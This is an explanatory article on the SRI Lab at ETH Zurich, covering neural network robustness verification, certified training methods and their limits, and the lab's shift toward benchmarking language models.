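# The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich: from neural network verification to testing language models against the EU AI Act

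## What is the SRI Lab, and how does it prove that a neural network is robust?

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), led by Martin Vechev, is a group in the computer science department of ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland. The lab started in programming languages and program analysis, the study of how to establish facts about a program without running it on every possible input. In 2018 it began applying program analysis methods to neural networks, and its verifiers (programs that try to prove properties of a network) helped to found neural network verification as a field. The lab now lists large language models first among its research subjects, and the list still includes robustness certification.

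### What there is to prove

A network that classifies images can give different labels to two images that a person can hardly tell apart. To exploit this, an attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and slightly alters its pixels until the label changes. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues cite attacks that work on physical objects and others that work even when the attacker cannot see inside the network.

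Testing cannot rule such examples out. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to try.

The lab set out to prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single input value. For an image x₀ and a perturbation radius ε, the region therefore contains every image whose pixels each lie within ε of the corresponding pixel of x₀. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to a tenth of its range. Each proof covers only the region around one image, so another image needs a new proof.

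A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that verifying networks with piecewise-linear activations is NP-complete, and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. The lab's first verifiers were sound but incomplete.

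They did so by abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for ordinary programs. It analyses a program on whole sets of inputs at once, using shapes that are sure to contain every possible result. One chooses a family of shapes (an abstract domain) and, for each operation in the program, a rule that takes a shape and returns another containing everything the operation could produce from it. Applying the rules in order carries the input region through to the output. If the final shape lies entirely where the right label scores highest, the property holds for every input in the region. Otherwise, either the property is false or the shapes were too loose to show that it is true, and the analysis alone cannot establish which.

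This method suits neural networks rather well, because the ones in question have no loops and mostly alternate two operations. In the first, an affine operation, each neuron takes a weighted sum of earlier values and adds a constant. The second is an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Many shapes pass through an affine operation exactly, but ReLU is harder to handle.

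### AI2 and DeepZ

AI2, from 2018, brought abstract interpretation to neural networks. Its simplest domain is the box, which stores one interval per neuron. Boxes take little compute, but they lose all relations between neurons. If a and b are always equal and both range over [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts a − b in [−2, 2], even though the difference is always zero.

Zonotopes keep some of these relations. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols,

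x = α₀ + α₁e₁ + … + αₚeₚ,

where each symbol e can take any value between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share a symbol. In the example a and b would both equal e₁, and the difference would cancel to zero as it should.

To pass a zonotope through a ReLU, AI2 cut the shape at zero, flattened the negative part and joined the two parts again. Neither the cut nor the join of zonotopes is exact in general, so precision leaked away at this step. Gehr and colleagues could still prove useful robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On networks of 1,200 neurons or more AI2 needed a few minutes where Reluplex, a verifier based on constraint solving, took hours. (Reluplex is complete and AI2 is not, so the two tools were not doing quite the same job.)

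DeepZ, the lab's next verifier, replaced the cut and join with a direct formula. Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU over that range in a parallelogram whose long sides have slope u/(u − l). The lower side passes through the origin, and the upper one joins the two ends of the graph. Singh, Gehr and colleagues prove in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that this slope gives the smallest area of any such parallelogram. Each such neuron adds one new noise symbol. A larger radius ε leaves more neurons with an undecided sign, which slows the analysis.

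DeepZ's headline result is for ConvSuper, a convolutional MNIST network with about 88,500 hidden units. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 97%, taking 133 seconds on average. The test set was small (the first 100 MNIST test images), and the network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes such proofs easier. The result also depends heavily on the radius ε. On ConvBig, a smaller network also trained with DiffAI, DeepZ verified 97% at ε = 0.1 but only 37% at ε = 0.3.

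### DeepPoly

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used another shape in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. For each neuron, their verifier, DeepPoly, stores a plain interval and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, in terms of earlier neurons.

For a ReLU whose input can take either sign, the upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of the graph:

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

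ReLU(x) is never below 0 and never below x, so either can serve as a lower bound. Keeping both would give the tightest convex shape, a triangle, but a sum over p such neurons with positive weights would then have 2^p possible lower bounds. DeepPoly keeps only the bound that encloses the smaller area, which is x when u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise.

DeepPoly uses these bounds in a process called back-substitution. To find a lower bound on a neuron's value, it writes the neuron as a weighted sum over the previous layer. It then replaces each term with its linear bound, using the lower bound where the weight is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only input pixels remain, then substitutes their ranges. Because the ranges go in last, terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel first. To prove robustness for label k, the verifier computes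 a lower bound on the score for k minus the score for each other label. If all these bounds are above zero, no input in the region can change the label.

We can compare the three domains using a single ReLU. Let y = x − ReLU(x), where x is in [−1, 2]. If x is negative, y equals x, and otherwise y is 0, so the true range of y is [−1, 0]. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.5.

- Intervals: ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [−1 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−3, 2]. No proof.
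- DeepZ's parallelogram: (2/3)x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). This puts y between (x − 2)/3 and x/3, that is, in [−1, 2/3]. Closer, but still no proof.
- DeepPoly: here u = 2 is greater than −l = 1, so the lower bound is x, and x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). Substituting gives y ≤ x − x = 0 and y ≥ x − (2/3)(x + 1) = (x − 2)/3 ≥ −1. The range is [−1, 0], which is exact, and the proof succeeds.

DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same upper line, so their results differ only because of their lower bounds. DeepPoly's result also depends on choosing the right lower bound. With 0 instead of x, DeepPoly could only have shown y ≤ 2, as intervals did.

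A verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can be unsound on a computer, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. DeepZ and DeepPoly round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their proofs also cover rounding errors. Singh and colleagues point out that two competitors, Reluplex and Fast-Lin, did not do this. The researchers also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to image rotations, by splitting the range of angles into small intervals and proving robustness for each one separately.

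### Groups of neurons: PRIMA, and the ERAN toolbox

DeepPoly's exact answer above was partly luck, since the example had just one ReLU. With two, a new kind of error appears. The first layer of the worked example in the DeepPoly paper takes inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest possible value of a + b is 2, but intervals give an upper bound of 4 and DeepPoly gives 3. Each of a and b can reach 2, but not together, because a is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then b is 0. A method that relaxes one neuron at a time cannot capture this dependence, so even storing the full triangle for each neuron would still give 3. In deep networks, such errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

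*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by relaxing several neurons jointly. It picks small, overlapping groups of neurons from a layer, with three per group in the experiments, and bounds each group's inputs as well as their sums and differences. It then splits the resulting region by the sign of each input. Within each piece, every ReLU is either always 0 or always equal to its input, so it can be represented exactly. Finally, PRIMA encloses all the pieces in one convex shape that relates the group's inputs to its outputs. For the pair above, such a shape can supply the inequality a + b ≤ x₁ + 1, which gives the correct maximum of 2, whereas DeepPoly has only a + b ≤ x₁ + 2.

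Computing the tightest such shape exactly takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs, while PRIMA's approximation takes under 50 milliseconds. A linear-programming solver then combines the inequalities from all groups with the rest of the network and tries to prove the property.

The standard test was a small MNIST network that the literature calls 6x100, although it has five hidden layers. It has about 500 neurons and was trained in the ordinary way, without trying to make it easier to verify. The network classified 960 of the first 1,000 test images correctly. At ε = 0.026, attacks succeeded on 118 of those, leaving at most 842 that a sound verifier could prove robust. PRIMA certified 510, taking 159 seconds per image on average, and left 332 undecided. The older DeepPoly certified about 16% of the images, roughly a third as many as PRIMA. DeepZ reached 97% on a network more than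 a hundred times larger and at a wider radius, which suggests that training can matter more than size.

The lab released these verifiers together as *ERAN*, which supersedes AI2. ERAN includes DeepZ, DeepPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, and two refinements that call exact solvers. One of the refinements uses PRIMA's joint relaxations. The largest network included with ERAN is a residual network with 967,000 units. When a proof fails, ERAN searches for an adversarial example, so a run can end in a proof, a counterexample or neither. The floating-point guarantee does not cover the solvers in the two refinements, so PRIMA's certificates are weaker than DeepPoly's in that respect.

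The lab's figures for ERAN also show that DeepPoly was not always better than DeepZ. On ConvBig at ε = 0.2, DeepPoly verified 78% and DeepZ 79%. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly verified more, 43% to 37%, but took 88 seconds to DeepZ's 17. Either verifier can verify more than the other because neither one's shape for a ReLU contains the other's.

### Branch-and-bound: MN-BaB

A single convex relaxation, however good, will fail to prove some true properties. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* by splitting the problem into cases. Their verifier, MN-BaB, first tries to prove the property directly. If that fails, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and creates two cases, one where the input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs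 no relaxation. MN-BaB bounds both cases and splits again wherever a bound is still too weak. The search ends when every case is proved, which proves the property, or when MN-BaB finds a concrete input that violates it.

The procedure is complete because, in the worst case, it splits every undecided ReLU. Each remaining case then contains a purely linear network, whose bounds can be computed exactly, and the property holds if and only if all those bounds are positive. The number of cases can double with every split, though, so whether a proof is practical depends on how many splits it needs. PRIMA's joint constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude on the two residual networks that the team studied in detail.

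The comparison with ERAN, which combined PRIMA with a partial exact encoding in these runs, had mixed results. The table shows the average runtime per image and the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. For MN-BaB, it shows results for the better of two rules for choosing splits.

| Network | ε | ERAN | MN-BaB | Upper limit from attacks |
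|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2% (38 s) | 71.0% (21 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5% (142 s) | 19.2% (86 s) | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2% (128 s) | 51.5% (37 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11.0% (363 s) | 23.0% (371 s) | 70.0% |

(CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. The ResNet8-A figures rest on 100 images and the others on 1,000.)

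On ConvSmall, ERAN settled every image and MN-BaB fell slightly short. On ConvSuper, ERAN proved almost nothing, while MN-BaB proved about half of the images that the attacks had failed to refute. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that several established test networks had become too easy, and that new verifiers should be tested on more accurate and less regularised ones. On ResNet8-A, their own network of this kind, 47% of the images were neither proved nor refuted within the limit of a few minutes, although MN-BaB is complete and would settle every image given enough time.

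### Which verifiers lead now

All of this work is old by the standards of the field. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on common problems and hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so unsound tools score badly.

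α,β-CROWN, from a team under Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). It was followed by Vibecheck from Stony Brook University, PyRAT from the French institute CEA-List and NeuralSAT from George Mason University. None of the thirteen tools in the ranking comes from ETH Zurich. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

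Newer verifiers use methods similar to those of AI2 and DeepPoly. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network and adds branch-and-bound. Its basic bounds come from an earlier method called CROWN, and Müller and colleagues noted that they are equivalent to DeepPoly's. DeepPoly sets the slope of a ReLU's lower bound to either 0 or 1, while α,β-CROWN uses a GPU to search for the best value from 0 to 1. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes, which makes it fairly similar to AI2. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, adjustable slopes and branch-and-bound. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

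Recent papers refine the same parts. Shmuel and Katz kept joint relaxation but applied it only to a few well-chosen neurons. With this change, Marabou, an established verifier, solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) changes how α,β-CROWN chooses splits. When a proof fails, the linear bounds identify the input where the relaxed network does worst. MN-BaB already computed such an input to check whether it was a real counterexample. Li and colleagues also use it to find which neuron's relaxation caused the failure, and they split on that neuron, which makes the search trees smaller.

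The networks in the competition have mostly stayed small. A classic benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance uses networks of 13,000 parameters, and the image classifiers for CIFAR-100 have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its test properties let only a single pixel vary. Transformers appear mainly as two vision models with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, tested at a radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, used fewer layers and attention heads because full-sized transformers are so hard to verify.

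## Can a network be trained so that the proof succeeds, and at what cost?

DeepZ's 97% on ConvSuper owed much to DiffAI, the lab's method for training networks that are easier to verify. A more common way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. The resulting networks are hard to fool but almost impossible to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), the lab's comparison of training methods, reports results for one such network, trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The network classified 88.67% of the test images correctly, and a strong set of attacks found no adversarial example for 72.41% of the test set. MN-BaB then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and proved none of them robust.

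### Training on the worst case

Training normally lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network's score for the right label falls behind the others. Robust training lowers the largest loss anywhere in the region around each training input:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the right label of x. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training estimates it from below, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that raise the loss and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. The true maximum may be higher than anything PGD finds, so a low loss on attacked images proves nothing.

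DiffAI bounds the maximum from above instead. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) runs abstract interpretation inside the training loop. The bounds depend on the weights through simple arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that training works well with the simplest domain, the box, given a suitable loss and careful tuning. The field adopted their name for this method, interval bound propagation (IBP).

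An IBP training step starts with a box around the training input, with centre c and radius r. An affine layer with weights W and constants b turns it into a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU applies to the two ends of each interval. At the last layer, IBP takes the lower bound l_y for the right label's score and the upper bound uᵢ for every wrong label i, and computes the usual cross-entropy loss as if these were the network's real scores:

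L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(uᵢ − l_y)).

No input in the region can produce a higher loss than this.

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the scores s₁ = ReLU(w·x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = ReLU(w·x₁ − x₂), with w = 1. The input is (0.6, 0.2), the correct label is 1, and ε = 0.1.

- At the input itself the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.51.
- The worst point in the region has x₂ = 0.1, where the scores differ by only 0.2. The loss there is 0.60, the most that an attack could find.
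- Intervals put s₁ in [0.6, 1.0] and s₂ in [0.2, 0.6]. The loss is 0.69, and the proof fails because s₂ might equal s₁.

The network is in fact robust, since s₁ − s₂ = 2x₂ is always at least 0.2. Interval analysis misses this because it lets w·x₁ take different values in the two scores. The gap it can prove is 0.2 − 0.2w, so gradient descent lowers w. At w = 0.8 the bounds are s₁ ≥ 0.5 and s₂ ≤ 0.46, and the proof succeeds, although the true difference between the scores has not changed.

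In real networks, IBP training tends to switch neurons off, because an inactive neuron adds no width to the boxes, and the network loses capacity it could have used for classification. Training is also unstable if it begins at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore started from ε = 0 and raised it over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Later work shortened this schedule with better initial weights and extra regularisation. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019), the lab extended DiffAI to much larger networks, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

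### Why the loosest bounds train best

DeepPoly would have proved the example above at w = 1, because back-substitution cancels the shared term. But training with DeepPoly's bounds is slower than training with intervals, and it gives worse networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that linear relaxations can slow training by a factor of hundreds. The worse networks are much harder to explain than the slowdown, since one would expect DeepPoly's bounds to give better ones.

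In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, by counting the images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network as the radius grew.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified after training |
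|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

(hBox keeps exact relations between neurons until it meets a ReLU of undecided sign. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and DeepPoly's method for the output.)

Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never certify fewer inputs. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so the problem must be how gradient descent searches for weights. They traced this problem to two properties of the loss.

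One is continuity. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]. When w is slightly below 0, DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound for the ReLU, so the output's lower bound is 1. When w is slightly above 0, DeepPoly uses x + w instead. Its minimum is w − 1, so the output's lower bound drops to w, which is nearly 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump, and a large network has many of them.

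The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If all first-layer weights shift by δ along the gradient, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights, so its bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ, and each further layer raises their degree. Jovanović and colleagues calculate a worst-case degree of 2·3^B·M^(B+1), where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of ReLU-and-affine blocks after the first three layers. For four affine layers of 100 neurons each, the worst case is 18 million. Actual degrees may be far lower, but such losses can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

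Their most direct evidence comes from intervals they loosened on purpose. In one version they widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In the others the widening jumped between values as the bounds moved, but never exceeded that amount. At a setting of 1.5, the fixed version certified 77.3%, the version with the fewest jumps 79.6%, and the version with the most jumps 11.3%, no better than guessing. So tighter bounds help when the loss has few jumps, but enough jumps can ruin training even with tighter bounds.

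The case is weaker for the relaxations people use in practice, because they differ in all three properties. As an exception, CROWN-IBP (R) slightly beat IBP on one of two networks for FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), 41.1% to 40.4%. The team tried many modified relaxations, but fixing one property usually harmed another, and none beat IBP.

### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

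Even if intervals train best, their looseness might limit what training can achieve. The lab has proved some theorems that suggest it does and others that suggest it doesn't.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that interval-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set. For any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the function's true range on every box to within that tolerance. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the result to a broader class of activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020).

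*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives the negative results. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, correctly classifies the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −, + and −. It is robust at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbouring points. But for inputs in [−r, r], interval arithmetic allows both ReLU terms to equal r at once, so it can only show that f ≥ 1 − 2r, and the proof fails when r is 0.5 or more.

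No other ReLU network can fully avoid this problem. If a network is robust at every radius below 1, its output must change sign at −1 and at 1, so the output is zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network takes the same value at two points, some interval strictly between them has computed bounds that include that value. Here that value is zero, so for some interval inside (−1, 1), interval analysis cannot prove that the label stays positive.

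The two theorems are compatible because the negative one rules out only a single network that is provable at every radius up to the halfway point. For any fixed radius below 1, say 0.99, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that interval analysis can verify. Certified training aims at one fixed radius, so the three-point theorem alone cannot explain the low certified accuracies seen in practice, although Mirman and colleagues, who proved it, present it as an explanation.

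Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.5, that is nine points. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust on these points, but intervals cannot prove it. Wang and colleagues showed that networks with two hidden layers can be interval-certifiable approximators, so a second hidden layer removes this limit.

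### Giving up a sound loss

A network that keeps interval errors small everywhere has little freedom left to classify well. Since 2023 the leading methods have therefore combined interval bounds with adversarial attacks, so their training losses no longer bound the true worst-case loss.

SABR, a training method from the lab, uses a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss, then propagates only a small box around that point. The box has radius λε, for some λ below 1, and lies inside the full region. Propagating the smaller box causes much less interval error, and the box covers a part of the region where the network is likely to fail.

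TAPS, also from the lab, splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first layers, then uses PGD on the remaining layers to search the resulting box for a point with high loss. Because interval propagation overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, the errors partly cancel. The variant STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP, by De Palma and others, is simpler. It adds the two losses with a weight τ between 0 and 1:

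L = (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

An unsound training loss does not weaken the final certificate, because the loss only determines the network's weights. A sound verifier then checks the trained network over the whole region of radius ε, and its proof is valid however the weights were chosen. At worst, an unsound loss produces a network on which few proofs succeed.

The networks need a stronger verifier, though. Mao and colleagues compared interval bounds with nearly exact ones and found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. A complete verifier such as MN-BaB can make up for this.

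### What the guarantee costs

By 2024, each new method had better reported results than the last, but often with different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. CTBench put the methods into one codebase and compared them using the same seven-layer convolutional network, systematic tuning and the MN-BaB verifier. Mao and colleagues also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

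| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | – | 91.27% | – |
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP is about 12 points less accurate than standard training, and the proof succeeds for about 64% of test images. At 8/255, it is 37 points less accurate, and the proof succeeds for barely a third. The accuracy loss depends on the task as well as the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18% accuracy, compared with 99.50% for standard training, and 98.37% of test images are certified.

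Much of the apparent progress since IBP came from weak baselines. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, published figures gave IBP 8.15% more certified error than the best newer method, but the gap was only 2.48% when every method was properly tuned. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies only 0.13 points more than IBP, although it is almost 6 points more accurate. The gain at 2/255 is real, since MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy was about 10 points in the literature and is still more than 8 in CTBench.

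The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 had no certificate at ε = 0.3 from any of six certified training methods. If the methods failed independently, there would be almost no such images. Some images seem to be hard for all of these methods, so combining the methods would not help much.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, objected that CTBench compares methods at single settings, when each method can trade accuracy against certified accuracy. They tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark and kept those where neither figure could rise without the other falling. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR improved on its best earlier results by more than a point on both measures, and CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained nearly 6 points of accuracy. SABR was generally best for accuracy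 and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, every method, including plain IBP, was best at some trade-off between the two measures, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at large radii had stalled.

They also found that researchers, including the CTBench team, commonly tune their settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

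The newest training method, AD-CERT (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), brings small gains. It keeps the interval loss but changes the attack loss. An adversarially trained "teacher" network supplies probabilities for each label on the clean image, and the new network learns to match them on the attacked image. AD-CERT reaches 79.21% accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. At the larger radius it is almost 20 points less accurate than its own teacher, which resists attacks better but has essentially no certificates.

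In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%, with 54.84% accuracy). At the smaller radius of 2/255, however, it certifies 56.94%, about 8 points less than AD-CERT. SortNet is an older design that does not use the usual ReLU layers. Its architecture guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input.

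## How did the work come to include tests of language models?

Petar Tsankov and Martin Vechev co-wrote both AI2 and COMPL-AI, the set of language model benchmarks that the lab and its partners published in October 2024. AI2 produces proofs, whereas COMPL-AI runs a language model on a fixed set of tasks and averages the results. Most of the change in the lab's work came between 2021 and 2024, and the people involved have explained only part of it.

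### The lab before ChatGPT

The SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page lists eighteen papers from 2018 to 2021. Nearly all are about proving that neural networks are robust or training them to be robust, and none is about large language models.

The lab also had an older line of work on systems that learn from large collections of program code. This work led in 2016 to DeepCode, a company whose tool finds and repairs defects in code. In 2017 the lab presented a paper on modelling text character by character, so it was already familiar with language models.

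Vechev did not expect much from large language models, though. In March 2021 an interviewer for the European Research Council, which had funded the work on code, asked him whether his approach could still compete with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. According to ERC's *Building the next generation AI systems* (2021), he called his approach "significantly superior" to what GPT-3 could achieve, then or later, with its current approach. He said such models "completely fail when tasks require abstraction and reasoning", and he wanted to combine learning from data with symbolic search. His forecast now looks wrong, even allowing for the fact that later models did not rely on GPT-3's methods alone.

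In the same interview he named safety, robustness and fairness as areas of AI where Europe could lead. The European Commission proposed the AI Act six weeks later.

### Why the proofs did not carry over

The lab tried to certify networks that read text. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to Transformers, the type of network that language models use. Their verifier, DeepT, could prove that a network's answer stays the same whichever words in a long sequence are replaced by their synonyms. If 20 words have four versions each, there are 4^20 possible texts, or about 1.1 trillion. A Transformer turns each word into a vector, so a verifier can enclose the vectors of a word and its synonyms in one shape and analyse all the texts together. Checking them one at a time would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

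This works because the property is exact. A list of synonyms defines the inputs, and the model must give them all the same label. But people also insert, delete and reorder words, and certificates like DeepT's cover only substitutions, as *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out. The one technique that handled arbitrary edits worked on recurrent networks, an older kind.

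The same difficulty is clearer for fairness, which the lab had already proved in a simpler setting. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues began with a formal rule for which people count as similar, such as applicants whose records differ only in certain attributes. They trained a network to map similar people to points within a known distance ε of each other. A classifier that is locally robust at radius ε then provably treats those people alike, so proving robustness also proves fairness. For a chatbot's career advice, there is no agreed rule for which questions are similar or which answers amount to equal treatment. Truthfulness is no easier to specify formally, since that would require a definition of truth for any sentence the model might write.

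Even when a property can be stated exactly, language models are too large to verify this way. ERAN's largest network has under a million units, while language models often have billions of weights. Language models also use attention, which the early verifiers did not have to handle. An attention head, the part of a Transformer that selects which words to draw on, multiplies a "query" vector from one word by a "key" vector from another. Zonotopes pass through an affine layer exactly because one factor in each product is a fixed weight, but in attention both factors can vary. If a query and a key both equal the noise symbol e₁, for example, their product is e₁², which no zonotope can represent exactly.

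*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard with as few as two words when the query varies and each word's vector can move within a box. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time. Ataei also built a certificate whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, and tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It was tighter than CROWN's linear bounds on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This is progress, but each certificate covers only one head's contribution, and users care about the model's whole answer.

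*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that abstract interpretation so far works only on small networks and that researchers still lack an adequate mathematical description of changes in meaning. Based on progress in scaling abstract interpretation, it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Ataei's hardness result does not rule this out, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

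A verifier also needs every weight in the network, and companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret. Researchers can still test these models with a benchmark, which needs only their answers.

### What a certificate covers and what a score covers

One of the lab's results for ERAN illustrates the difference. It used a residual network for CIFAR-10, trained to make proofs easier, and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The network correctly classified 289 of the first 1,000 test images. Attacks changed its label for 36 of these, and PRIMA proved it robust on 249. The other four were undecided.

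Each of the 249 images has 3,072 colour values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and may change by up to 8 in either direction. The region around an image therefore holds up to 17^3072 images, and the proof covers them all, including any that an attacker might think of later. The attacks also found no adversarial example for the four undecided images, but one may still exist.

A language model's benchmark score is like the evidence about those four images. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 items drawn at random from some population of prompts. If its true failure rate on that population is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. So a perfect score is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million such prompts. The failure rate in real use could be higher, because users do not draw their prompts from the benchmark's population and attackers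 deliberately look for failures.

But certified accuracy, here 24.9%, is an average over a sample of images, so for new images it is an estimate like any other score. Each proof also covers only a very narrow property. A benchmark can at least test whether a model gives biased advice, which no existing certificate does for open-ended text.

### Measuring language models from outside

The lab's research on language models took the second approach. Three papers from 2024, for example, treat the model as a black box and study only its answers to questions.

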